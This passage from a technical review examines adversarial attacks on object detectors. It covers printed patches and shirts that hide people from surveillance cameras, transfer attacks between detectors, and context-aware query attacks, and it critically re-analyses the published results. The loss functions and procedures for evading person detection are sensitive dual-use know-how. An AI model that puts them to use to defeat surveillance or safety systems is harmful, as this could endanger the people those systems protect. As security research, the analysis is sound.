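| DPatch | 9.21 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The second test also varied the patch's size, angle and brightness, so clipping may not explain all of DPatch's decline. But both methods faced the same conditions, and Lee and Kolter judged the clipped DPatch only marginally better than a random image.

Their own, simpler method maximises the training loss against the true labels, as an untargeted PGD attack does. They suspect that DPatch's loss is weak because its only labelled box lies on the patch, in one cell of YOLO's grid. Once the detector recognises the patch, most of the loss is gone, even if it still detects every other object. With the true labels, every cell that overlaps an object contributes to the loss.

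DPatch's transfer results therefore come from patches that could not exist as images, and are poor evidence of whether real patches transfer. Lee and Kolter tested only YOLOv3, so they did not show whether a clipped patch transfers.

They also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam, where it suppressed detections of other objects but had less effect on distant ones. They reported no success rate for this test. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured how much printing weakened DPatch and a variant called Robust DPatch. In digital images, the patches lowered YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 and Faster R-CNN's from 0.98 to 0.77. With printed patches, the averages were 0.88 and 0.93.

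### Hiding a person

A patch on the object itself has an easier job, since it only has to hide what it partly covers. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of their body. They computed it on YOLOv2 by minimising three terms:

L = α · L_print + β · L_smooth + L_obj

The last term is the highest objectness score in the image. The printability term adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour a printer can produce. The smoothness term, known as total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

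L_smooth = Σ √( (p_i,j − p_i+1,j)² + (p_i,j − p_i,j+1)² )

A pixel with a value of 100 and neighbours of 103 and 104 adds 5 to this sum, while the same pixel with neighbours of 130 and 140 adds 50. The term therefore favours smooth colour transitions over noise, which a camera may not capture well. Thys and colleagues also rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and varied its size, brightness and contrast, as in expectation over transformation.

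Thys and colleagues measured how many people YOLOv2 still detected in the INRIA pedestrian photos, counting its detections on the unaltered photos as 100%. With a patch of random noise, it still detected 87.14%. A patch that minimised the objectness score reduced this to 26.46%, while one that minimised the class score reduced it to only 77.58%. Patches that used the class score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else. One came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it a teddy bear. They expected such a patch to transfer less well to detectors that have no teddy bear class.

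Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and suggested optimising for several architectures at once.

### From digital images to printed shirts

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, tried that and tested transfer far more thoroughly. They trained patches on 10,000 COCO images of people. Their loss covers all the candidate boxes instead of only the highest-scoring one:

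L = Σ max( s + 1, 0 )²

Here s is a candidate's raw score, which is positive if the detector detects a person or object there. A score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a score of 0 adds 1, and a score of −1 or less adds nothing, so candidates already well below the threshold don't affect the optimisation. For an ensemble, Wu and colleagues add up the losses of all its detectors.

These are some of their results, as average precision on the "person" class. The Faster R-CNN here has a ResNet-50 backbone and uses features at several scales.

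| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Trained on YOLOv3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |

The grey patch is a control for all the other rows. It has no adversarial pattern and works only by covering part of the person, yet Faster R-CNN loses 32 points to it, more than half of the 61 points it loses to the YOLOv2 patch. Transfer results without such a control overstate the pattern's contribution.

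The YOLOv2 patch transfers very well and does slightly more damage to Faster R-CNN than Faster R-CNN's own patch does. In the other direction, transfer to YOLOv3 is much weaker.

The ensemble patch is disappointing against YOLOv3, which keeps 39.0 points against it but only 18.1 against the patch from YOLOv2 alone. The ensemble's results are close to those of the Faster R-CNN patch, so Faster R-CNN probably dominated the summed loss. However, Wu and colleagues found the ensemble patches the most effective on photos from other datasets.

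Wu and colleagues then took 630 photos with printed posters at 15 locations. The posters still worked, but less well than the digital patches. The Faster R-CNN in the table lost only a little accuracy. FCOS was the most vulnerable detector, although no patch had been trained on it or any other anchor-free detector. The YOLOv2 poster performed poorly when held upside down, so the effect depends on the pattern and not just on a colourful print in front of the body.

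To find out why printing weakens the attack, Wu and colleagues photographed small paper patches laid over printed pictures. This setup involved no fabric or change of scene, but success rates were only slightly higher than with the posters. They concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera's pixelation, compression and image processing.

The patches worked even less well on shirts than on posters. In 360 photos, sweatshirts printed with the pattern trained against YOLOv2 made YOLOv2 miss the wearer about half the time, and they did not transfer well to other detectors. FCOS, which the posters had fooled most easily, was quite robust to the shirts. Simulating crumpled fabric during training made the patches worse, probably because it made the optimisation harder. Averaging over more transformations therefore does not always improve a patch.

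### T-SEA: more transfer from one surrogate

An attacker may not have several suitable detectors to train on. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022; published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023) tries to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single surrogate. It treats poor transfer as overfitting, in which the patch exploits quirks of one detector that others don't share. T-SEA applies standard machine learning remedies for overfitting to three things.

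- The training images get small random crops, rotations and colour changes.
- The surrogate itself changes at random. Many networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. Half the time, T-SEA leaves a block's correction alone, and otherwise it multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 2.
- In 90% of cases, T-SEA covers a random square of the patch with grey, with sides 40% as long as the patch's. The patch then can't depend on any one region.

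Huang and colleagues trained a patch on each of eight detectors and tested it on the other seven. They used test images from INRIA and treated the detectors' output on clean images as ground truth, so mAP without a patch is 100 by definition. They compared their method with that of Thys and colleagues.

| Surrogate | T-SEA: mAP on the surrogate | Thys and colleagues: average mAP on the other seven | T-SEA: average mAP on the other seven |
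|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 1.73 | 36.46 | 9.16 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.76 | 57.19 | 40.28 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 0.51 | 61.83 | 47.93 |
| YOLOv4 | 4.22 | 36.17 | 14.18 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 4.11 | 55.90 | 42.35 |
| YOLOv5 | 1.37 | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.08 | 26.75 | 10.91 |
| SSD | 5.13 | 51.61 | 19.29 |

T-SEA improves transfer from every surrogate, but the average over all eight is still 25.5 on unseen detectors, compared with 3.2 on the surrogates. The often-quoted 9.16 is the best of the eight results. With YOLOv3-tiny as the surrogate, the result is 47.93.

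The three kinds of variation also account for less of the improvement than the table suggests. Before adding them, Huang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate schedule and trained with a smaller patch. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, these two adjustments alone reduced the average from 36.46 to 16.59, which is nearly three quarters of the total improvement. In a separate test on YOLOv5, covering part of the patch helped more than the other two kinds of variation.

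Faster R-CNN is the second-best surrogate in T-SEA's results, whereas Wu and colleagues found that its patches transferred poorly to YOLO. In T-SEA, a patch from Faster R-CNN leaves YOLOv3 with a score of 4.08, practically the same as the 4.48 left by a patch from YOLOv2. The two papers used different detector versions, training images and methods, any of which could explain the disagreement. It is therefore not safe to generalize that patches transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN but not back.

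A patch can lose as much effectiveness on new photographs as on a new detector. When Huang and colleagues tested the YOLOv5 patch on pictures of people from COCO instead of INRIA, mAP on YOLOv5 itself rose from 1.37 to 37.28. It averaged 38.87 on unseen detectors. Their only physical test was a demonstration with the patch displayed on an iPad. They tested no transformer detectors, and their method of varying the surrogate does not directly apply to them.

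### The pedestrian patches of 2026

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents TriPatch, which minimises the confidence of detected people, the overlap between their boxes and the true ones, and the overlap among the highest-scoring boxes. The last term is meant to make NMS delete more boxes. But NMS deletes fewer boxes when they overlap less, so the term probably helps only because it also multiplies by the boxes' confidence.

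Yan and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box, but they train each patch on one detector and apply it to others, so this is another transfer attack. They tested every pairing of eight detectors. On INRIA, mAP averages 10.4 when the surrogate and victim are the same detector and 16.4 when they differ. On COCO, the averages are 3.8 and 10.5.

The gap on INRIA is much smaller than T-SEA's, but partly because TriPatch is weaker on its own surrogates. The sets of detectors differ too: TriPatch's includes YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 but not SSD, which was among the hardest victims for T-SEA. Nor is there a grey patch for comparison. In one direction between Faster R-CNN and the YOLO detectors, the victims keep an mAP of 32 to 44 on INRIA. (The table's header and the text disagree about which direction this is.)

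The paper compares TriPatch directly with T-SEA and reports that TriPatch outperforms T-SEA on every detector. All of TriPatch's figures in that comparison are for patches tested on the detector they were trained on, so the comparison does not measure transfer. The paper also lists T-SEA at 31.16 on Faster R-CNN, whereas Huang and colleagues reported 3.08 under their own settings.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested clothing patterns made of polygons on several YOLO versions. Average precision was about 37% lower than with non-adversarial reference patterns, but all the detectors were from the YOLO family, so this is not evidence of transfer to other architectures. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above the street. They report a 74.8% success rate against YOLOv5 in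 physical tests and better transfer than earlier methods. TriPatch may have narrowed the gap between its effects on surrogate and unseen detectors, but its patches still do less damage on average to the unseen ones.

Physical tests are even less conclusive. TriPatch's measured trials used a patch 24 centimetres square at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and surveillance cameras are usually much farther away. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) photographed 30 types of patch at up to 9 metres to test detectors with defences. Average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew, and the patches did most damage within about 30 degrees of a frontal view.

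*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises the field for presenting isolated successes that hide how often patches fail. It proposes a standard test with life-sized cardboard figures, a screen that displays each patch in turn, and controlled lighting.

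## Do most attacks really need white-box access, and why?

Researchers use white-box access to compute DAG, TOG and most patches from a detector's gradients. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2022), Cai, Xie and colleagues wrote that "almost all existing attacks" on detectors focus on the white-box setting. A year later, in their paper on ensembles, Cai and colleagues wrote more cautiously that existing attacks mainly focus on that setting, with a few exceptions. Neither paper gives a count.

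Nearly all attacks need the full weights of some detector, but about half have also had some success against detectors whose weights the attacker never used.

### A count of 23 attacks

The 2025 version of the survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists 23 attacks and labels each with the access it assumes, which allows a rough check.

| Access according to the survey | Number of attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
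| White-box only | 9 | Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, UEA |
| White-box and grey-box | 2 | ADC |
| White-, grey- and black-box | 5 | DAG, DPatch, TOG |
| Black-box only | 7 | RAP, RAD, PRFA |

(UEA trains a network to produce perturbations, ADC picks false labels that fit the rest of the scene, RAD aims to transfer between detectors, and PRFA relies on queries.)

The labels include white-box access for 16 of the 23 attacks (70%) and black-box access for 12 (52%). "Mainly white-box" therefore describes the table fairly, but "almost all" does not. The claim fits better without the work of the people who made it. Cai and various co-authors produced three of the seven attacks labelled only black-box, including the attacks from the two papers that contain the claim. Only four of the other 20 attacks have that label.

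These percentages are rough because the table is a selection. Nguyen and colleagues focus on digital attacks, and their table leaves out Lee and Kolter's patch, Wu and colleagues' posters, T-SEA and Overload. All four rely on a detector's gradients, but the posters and T-SEA were also tested for transfer to other detectors. Counting all four as white-box and those two also as black-box would raise the white-box share to 74% and leave the black-box share at 52%.

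### Why the labels disagree

Nguyen and colleagues label attacks by their transfer results as well as by their method. If a white-box attack also works on a different kind of detector, they add "black-box" to its label. If it works on a version of the same detector with another backbone, training set or image resolution, they add "grey-box". They require "high transferability" but set no threshold for it.

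The survey doesn't seem to apply this rule consistently. DAG and RAP both use gradients from Faster R-CNN, and both papers test their attacks on R-FCN, a related two-stage detector. Yet the survey gives DAG all three labels and RAP only "black-box". Li and colleagues themselves call RAP a white-box attack on the detectors whose proposal networks it uses. Conversely, the survey labels Daedalus and Phantom Sponges white-box only, but elsewhere cites both as evidence that training on several detectors helps an attack work on an unseen one.

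UEA is disputed too. The survey labels it white-box only. In 2022, Cai and colleagues also put it among the attacks "mainly designed for whitebox attacks" and complained that such papers tested transfer on only a few detectors. Their 2023 paper, however, named a trained generative model, apparently UEA, as an exception to the white-box rule. UEA's generator learns from a detector's gradients and can then attack other detectors, so each label describes only part of the attack.

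It is clearer to ask two separate questions: whose gradients produce the perturbation, and which detectors does the paper test it on?

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Tested on | Survey's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN, R-FCN | White, grey and black |
| RAP | Faster R-CNN's proposal network | Faster R-CNN, R-FCN | Black |
| RAD | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 and eight other detectors | Black |
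| Cai and colleagues (2023) | Surrogate ensemble | The surrogates and unseen victims | Black |
| PRFA | None | The detectors it queries | Black |

On the first question, the attacks are even more uniform than Cai and colleagues claimed. In 21 of the 23, the attacker has full access to a detector and uses its gradients either to compute the perturbation or to train a network that produces it. The two exceptions, PRFA and the Evaporate Attack, use only the victim detector's outputs. On the second question, the attacks split roughly in half.

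### What newer papers say

Recent papers partly support this claim, but they don't repeat the count. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call existing methods "frequently white-box" and tied to one architecture, a weaker claim than the 2022 one. They also introduce an exception, BlackCAtt, which can work from boxes and labels alone.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, classifies the person-hiding patch of Thys and colleagues as a white-box attack. Its examples of black-box attacks on detectors include changing the appearance of vehicles and projecting phantom objects. It also counts attacks that rely on surrogate models as black-box, so it has the same ambiguity as the survey by Nguyen and colleagues.

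Patch attacks differ somewhat from whole-image attacks. According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), transfer has become a mainstream approach for patches because they have to work in real time and on unfamiliar detectors. An attacker wearing a patch on a shirt can't wait for feedback from the camera. But the attacker still needs gradients from local detectors, often several at once, to train the patch.

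### Gradients are cheap and queries are not

An attacker who has the detector's weights can compute the exact gradient for every pixel value in one backward pass. TOG's ten rounds on Faster R-CNN take only about twelve times as long as one ordinary detection.

Researchers can also get the weights easily. Cai and colleagues took both their surrogates and their victims from MMDetection, a public collection of trained detectors. They had the victims' weights but didn't use them for the attack. This is a reasonable way to simulate a black-box attacker, but a researcher who has the weights and wants to show that a detector is vulnerable has little reason to do without the gradients. Someone attacking a company's private detector doesn't have the weights, so they can't compute its gradients.

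Without gradients, the attacker has to learn from queries. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) cites a query attack that works well but needs over 30,000 queries. At 30 images per second, that takes almost 17 minutes of continuous queries. The detector's owner could easily notice them, and might also charge for them or limit their number.

A single query gives the attacker very little information, even if the attacker knows where to look. BlackCAtt first searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce a detection when the rest of the image is masked. In a preliminary test, Navaratnarajah and colleagues disturbed those pixels once, without refining the change. Disturbing those inside the bounding box removed 7.8% of YOLOv11's detections and 0.10% of detections by RT-DETR, a transformer detector. The complete method does much better, but it uses more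 queries to refine the change.

### Detectors are poor substitutes for each other

The alternative to querying the target is to craft the attack on a surrogate model. This works better for classifiers than for detectors because nearly all classifiers use the same loss, cross-entropy, and their losses are of similar size. Detectors have different losses because they have different components. Faster R-CNN's loss, for example, includes terms for its proposal network, which YOLO doesn't have. An attack like RAP, which targets the proposal network, therefore can't use YOLO as a surrogate.

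TOG avoids this problem because it uses the detector's own training loss. But an attacker who combines several detectors then has to add losses of very different sizes.

Even if the surrogate has a suitable loss, the perturbation may overfit to details of that one network, as patches can. DAG's transfer results show how specific these details can be.

### DAG: the backbone matters most

Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on versions of Faster R-CNN and tested them on other versions and on R-FCN. The versions had one of two backbones, VGG-16 or the smaller ZFNet, and their training images came from VOC 2007 alone or from VOC 2007 and 2012. These are some of the results, as mAP on the VOC 2007 test set:

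| Perturbation computed on | ZFNet, VOC 2007 | ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | VGG-16, VOC 2007 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 75.87 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 74.79 |
| Sum of both | 3.98 | 21.63 | 7.00 | 71.56 |

The perturbation generated from the first ZFNet detector lowers that detector's score by 55 points. The score drops by 39 points for the ZFNet detector with more training images, but by only 3 for the VGG-16 detector and 2 for R-FCN. The ZFNet and VGG-16 versions of Faster R-CNN have the same two stages, kind of proposal network and training images, so changing the backbone was enough to remove almost all of the effect.

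Most of the transfer between the two ZFNet detectors doesn't depend on the many training images they share. Xie and colleagues tested a pair of ZFNet detectors with no training images in common, and the perturbation from one still reduced the other's mAP from 56.03 to 25.40.

A shared backbone can matter more than a shared task. Xie and colleagues also attacked segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. On a smaller set of 687 images, a perturbation from a segmentation network with a VGG backbone reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 from 68.88 to 56.33. A perturbation from another detector, Faster R-CNN with ZFNet, reduced it only to 66.63.

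Adding together perturbations from different backbones makes the attack transfer better. The two perturbations in the table lowered R-FCN's score by 2.2 and 3.3 points separately and by 6.5 points together. The best pair, from the two detectors with more training images, reduced it from 78.06 to 67.25. The combined perturbation's larger size doesn't explain the drop, because R-FCN still scored 77.71 when Xie and colleagues shuffled the perturbation's rows and columns. But R-FCN is still useful at 67.25, whereas the same perturbation left both of its source detectors below 5.

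DAG's "black-box" label is therefore based on fairly small effects. RAP's results on R-FCN are similar. The perturbation that lowered the score of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 by nearly 47 points lowered R-FCN's by only 8, from 60.1 to 52.0. Li and colleagues reduced R-FCN's score to 47.0 by adding up perturbations from five proposal networks and halving the sum.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger study of a different task. It tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 networks that distinguish real images from fakes. Attacks transferred better between networks with the same backbone or shared training data. The exact backbone mattered most for one attack method, and the training and pretraining data mattered most for another. Deepfake detectors don't draw boxes, so this is only indirect evidence about object detectors.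 But it suggests that the black-box results of Cai and colleagues may overstate how well attacks transfer to private detectors, since their surrogates and victims were all trained on COCO 2017.

### RAD: attacking what detectors have in common

Relevance Attack on Detectors (RAD), by Chen, He and colleagues, is meant to avoid this overfitting by attacking a feature that different detectors share, the relevance map. This is a heat map of how much each pixel contributed to a detector's output. Software computes it by working backwards through the network from that output. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and two units contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.6 and 0.2.

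Chen and colleagues noticed that different detectors have similar relevance maps for the same image. A stop sign is relevant to all of them in roughly the same places. RAD therefore suppresses the relevance map instead of the scores themselves:

1. It selects 20 outputs of the surrogate, from the boxes with the highest confidence, and computes a joint relevance map for them.
2. It computes the gradient of this map with respect to the image, and averages it over darker copies of the image, with all pixel values halved, quartered and so on.
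3. It changes the image to weaken the map and clips the perturbation to a budget of 16. It repeats the whole procedure ten times.

With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, Chen and colleagues tested RAD on the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017. They ran DAG on the same surrogate, so DAG can be adapted to one-stage detectors. As a control, they added random noise to the images. These are the mAP values for YOLOv3 and five of the eight victims:

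| Detector | No attack | Random noise | DAG | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 33.4 | 31.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 35.0 |

RAD transfers better than DAG to every victim detector. It cut mAP by more than half on six of the eight, not on all eight as the paper's abstract claims. Hybrid Task Cascade kept just over half of its mAP, and EfficientDet, the most accurate of the eight, kept almost two thirds.

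Faster R-CNN loses 23.7 points to RAD, but the noise column shows that it also loses 9.1 to random noise, so the adversarial pattern doesn't account for the whole loss. The noise was somewhat stronger than RAD's perturbation (a typical change of 9 per pixel value, compared with about 6.5), so the 9.1 points probably overstate the loss that an arbitrary change of RAD's size would cause.

The relevance map doesn't account for all of RAD's lead over DAG either. RAD beats DAG by 6.4 points on Faster R-CNN, but without the averaging over darker copies it leaves the detector at 20.5. The averaging therefore accounts for 3.5 points of the lead, and the map for at most the other 2.9. DAG might have gained from the same averaging.

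The attacker's choice of relevance map also matters. When Chen and colleagues attacked the relevance of the boxes' sizes instead of their classes, Faster R-CNN kept an mAP of 32.5, so the attack did no better than random noise. They suggest that class relevance transfers because detectors generally use a pretrained classifier to extract features. Consistent with this, they found that a perturbation generator trained only against an image classifier reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 22.8, slightly lower than DAG did with YOLOv3 as its surrogate.

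DAG did far more damage here than in its original tests, where it lowered the scores of detectors with another backbone by only a few points. Larger perturbations are a likely reason. Xie and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded on the source model, and the typical change to a pixel was well below 1. Chen and colleagues ran every attack for ten rounds with a step length of 2 and a budget of 16. They also found that RAD's effect on other detectors increased steeply as the budget rose from 8 to 12. An attacker without the victim's weights can therefore partly compensate with a larger perturbation, but larger perturbations are easier to notice.

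### The distortion-aware attack of 2024

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest transfer results from a single surrogate. The attack raises the surrogate's whole training loss, but changes only the pixels inside the boxes the surrogate currently detects. After each round, it reruns the surrogate to update the boxes. It stops when no boxes are left, or when it reaches a chosen level of distortion or success.

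Pham and colleagues tested perturbations from five sizes of YOLOv8, from the smallest, YOLOv8n, to the largest, YOLOv8x, and from three other detectors. One of these, Swin-T, has a transformer backbone. These are some of the mAP values on COCO:

| Perturbation computed on | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Swin-T | YOLOv8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.90 | 22.90 | 32.47 | 40.02 |
| YOLOv8n | 13.57 | 10.69 | 17.22 | 29.52 |
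| YOLOv8x | 5.32 | 3.58 | 8.57 | 0.05 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.10 | 0.60 | 12.70 | 13.96 |

The perturbation from YOLOv8x leaves Faster R-CNN with 5.32 points, compared with 17.0 for RAD. The Faster R-CNN perturbation damages RetinaNet almost as much as it damages Faster R-CNN itself. Pham and colleagues list both detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, so this similarity agrees with DAG's results.

Pham and colleagues conclude that larger surrogates produce more general perturbations. But larger surrogates are harder to fool, so the attack changes the image more. In one example, YOLOv8x needed about 140 times as much distortion as YOLOv8n, on a scale based on the correlation between the original and altered images. The YOLOv8x perturbation might transfer better simply because it is larger. The researchers state no pixel budget and report no test with random noise, so their results can't rule this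 out.

Pham and colleagues also set the confidence threshold to 0.5, which presumably removes every box below it before the evaluation, so their scores are not ordinary mAP values. An attack that only lowers confidence can reduce these scores even though ordinary mAP might hardly change, which makes the attack look stronger than it would in Chen and colleagues' test.

Their comparison with DAG has further problems. Their "success rate" is the relative fall in mAP, so a drop from 27.90 to 5.32 counts as 81%. For DAG they give about 16%, which is the fall in R-FCN's mAP from 76.40 to 63.93 in the original DAG paper, under the sum of two perturbations. The two figures come from different detectors and perturbations of different sizes.

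On VOC 2012 images, perturbations from YOLOv8n, the surrogate that needs the least distortion, left all eight detectors with an mAP of 1.25 or less, including YOLOv8x, which had started at 64.00. If this result holds, an attacker gains almost nothing from having the victim's weights. It needs to be repeated with a fixed pixel budget and a noise control before anyone relies on it, because perturbations from Faster R-CNN on the same images left YOLOv8x with 19.75, and no other single-surrogate attack on whole images has come close to the YOLOv8n result.

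## How does an attack use scene context and a handful of queries?

An attacker who can see the victim detector's output a few times can prepare several perturbations and submit them one at a time until one works, so no single perturbation has to transfer reliably. The 2022 context-aware attack by Cai and colleagues works this way. It tries to make the detector mislabel one chosen object, called the victim object, and its perturbations differ in what they do to the rest of the scene.

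A detector's output for one object often depends on the objects around it, and the attack exploits this. If the attacker wants a bird reported as a table, it may help to make the detector also report a chair nearby. The chair is a helper object, one that the attacker relabels or invents so that the false scene looks plausible.

### From co-occurrence counts to a false scene

Cai and colleagues use three graphs, whose nodes are object classes, to describe normal scenes. The co-occurrence graph records how often two classes appear in the same image. The distance graph records how far apart they usually are, and the size graph records how large they usually are.

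In one example, the attacker wants the detector to label a bird as a table. A chair accompanies a table with a probability of 0.46, so "chair" is a good label for a helper object. If the image already has a suitable object, the attacker can relabel it as a chair. Otherwise, the attacker invents a chair and uses the distance and size graphs to give it a believable position and size.

The 0.46 may be the chair's share of all the table's pairings with other classes, rather than the share of images with a table that also have a chair. A follow-up paper, *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022), counts how often each pair of classes appears together and divides each count by the sum of its row, and the first paper may have done the same. Suppose 50 images contain a table, and a chair appears in 46 of them, a person in 38 and a bottle in 16.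 The row adds up to 100, so the entry for "chair" is 0.46, even though 92% of the images with a table also have a chair. An attacker can still use these entries to choose a helper, because they show which companions are more common than others.

The result is an attack plan, a list of false labels and boxes that the perturbation should produce. The first plan changes only the bird's label to "table". The second also adds a chair, and each later plan adds one more helper object.

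### One perturbation for two surrogates

The attacker computes each perturbation on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, using the attack plan as the false labelling y*. The joint loss is a weighted sum of the two detectors' training losses:

L = α₁ · L_FasterRCNN(x + δ, y*) + α₂ · L_YOLOv3(x + δ, y*)

The attacker lowers this loss with PGD.

According to Cai and colleagues in their 2023 paper on ensembles, the context-aware attack fixes α₁ at four times α₂. This corrects only part of the nearly 60-fold difference between the two losses, so YOLOv3's is still about 15 times as large. The success rates on the two surrogates fit this explanation. On VOC at a budget of 10, the attack succeeds on 75.6% of images against YOLOv3 but only 55.8% against Faster R-CNN. (The 2023 paper replaces the fixed weights with balanced and searched ones.)

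Adding helper objects to the plan doesn't always improve the attack, because all the false labels have to share one perturbation and one budget. A pixel change that helps produce the chair label may make the table label less likely.

### Up to six attempts

The complete attack works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses the victim object and a false class for it.
2. They compute a perturbation that changes only this object's label, and submit the image to the victim detector.
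3. If the detector reports the false class in the right place, they stop.
4. Otherwise, they add one helper object to the plan, compute a new perturbation and submit the new image.
5. They give up after six images.

The attacker needs only the victim's boxes and labels, not its confidence scores. The attacker uses them only to decide whether to stop, not to choose the next plan, so an attack can end in seven ways, either with success on one of the six images or with failure on all of them. An attacker could compute all six images in advance and submit them without looking at the victim's output, and at least one would work just as often. The feedback matters when the attacker needs to know which image works, for instance to use only that one later.

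### How much of the gain comes from context?

Cai and colleagues tested the attack on 500 images from VOC and 500 from COCO. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the target label at an IoU above 0.3 with the victim object, which is a fairly generous rule. The original label doesn't have to disappear, and NMS usually removes duplicates only within a class, so a detector that reports both a bird and a table in the same place would still count as fooled. The helper objects don't have to appear either.

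To find out whether plausible scenes help, Cai and colleagues compared three versions of the attack. The baseline has no helper objects, the second version chooses helpers at random, and the third chooses them with the context graphs. These are the average success rates over six black-box victims, on VOC at a budget of 10:

| Version | Average success rate | Attempts per image |
|---|---|---|
| No helper objects | 17.6% | Apparently 1 |
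| Random helper objects | 26.7% | Up to 6 |
| Helper objects chosen by context | 29.2% | Up to 6 |

The context-aware attack beats the baseline by 11.6 points. Adding randomly chosen helpers accounts for 9.1 of those points (78%), and choosing the helpers by context adds the other 2.5.

The comparison with the baseline is also unfair, because the three versions don't seem to have had the same number of attempts. The baseline has no helper objects, so its plan would be the same every round and it would have nothing new to submit after its first image. The other two versions can still succeed after five failed attempts.

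Retries alone could explain the whole difference between the baseline and random helpers, even if each retry rarely succeeded. The baseline fails on 82.4% of images. If each of five further attempts succeeded on only 2.3% of the images still unsolved, the total success rate would reach 26.7%. A fairer baseline would also get six attempts, for instance by starting the optimisation from six different random perturbations. Without such a test, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement comes from the helper objects and how much from trying again.

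The 2.5-point difference between random and context-based helpers is better evidence that context helps, since both versions had up to six attempts. But the difference is small, given that the standard error for a single victim is about two points with 500 images and a success rate near 28%. Averaging over six victims makes the result more reliable, though less so than six independent tests would, because all six used the same images. Context probably helps a little against ordinary detectors, but retrying may well help more.

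The attack's success also varies widely between victims. Cai and colleagues list its results in the 2023 paper for both surrogates and five of the victims, as percentages of attacked images:

| Detector | VOC, budget 10 | VOC, budget 20 | VOC, budget 30 | COCO, budget 10 | COCO, budget 20 | COCO, budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 55.8 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 41.2 | 64.4 | 68.6 |
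| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 75.6 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 54.4 | 70.0 | 75.4 |
| RetinaNet | 22.6 | 35.2 | 42.0 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Libra R-CNN | 20.4 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 11.2 | 22.2 | 27.2 |
| FoveaBox | 33.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 18.6 | 35.4 | 39.2 |
| FreeAnchor | 39.2 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 25.0 | 40.8 | 46.2 |
| DETR | 20.2 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 10.8 | 20.0 | 21.2 |

Raising the budget from 10 to 20 increases the average over the five victims on VOC from 27.2% to 43.2%, but raising it to 30 increases the average to only 49.4%. Libra R-CNN is a two-stage detector like Faster R-CNN, but at a budget of 10 it resists the attack about as well as DETR, which has a very different design.

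The rates on COCO are roughly half to two thirds of those on VOC. COCO has four times as many classes, so more wrong labels compete with the one the attacker wants. The evaluation on VOC may also make the attack look stronger, because it ignores any detection outside VOC's 20 classes. All the detectors were trained on COCO, so a perturbation can make them report classes that the evaluation doesn't count.

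### Defences that look for implausible scenes

Context may matter more when a defender explicitly checks whether each detected object fits the rest of the scene. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence called SCEME that does this. In the paper's example, an attacker makes a detector report a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Speed limit signs rarely stand next to a zebra crossing, so the crossing in the image reveals the attack.

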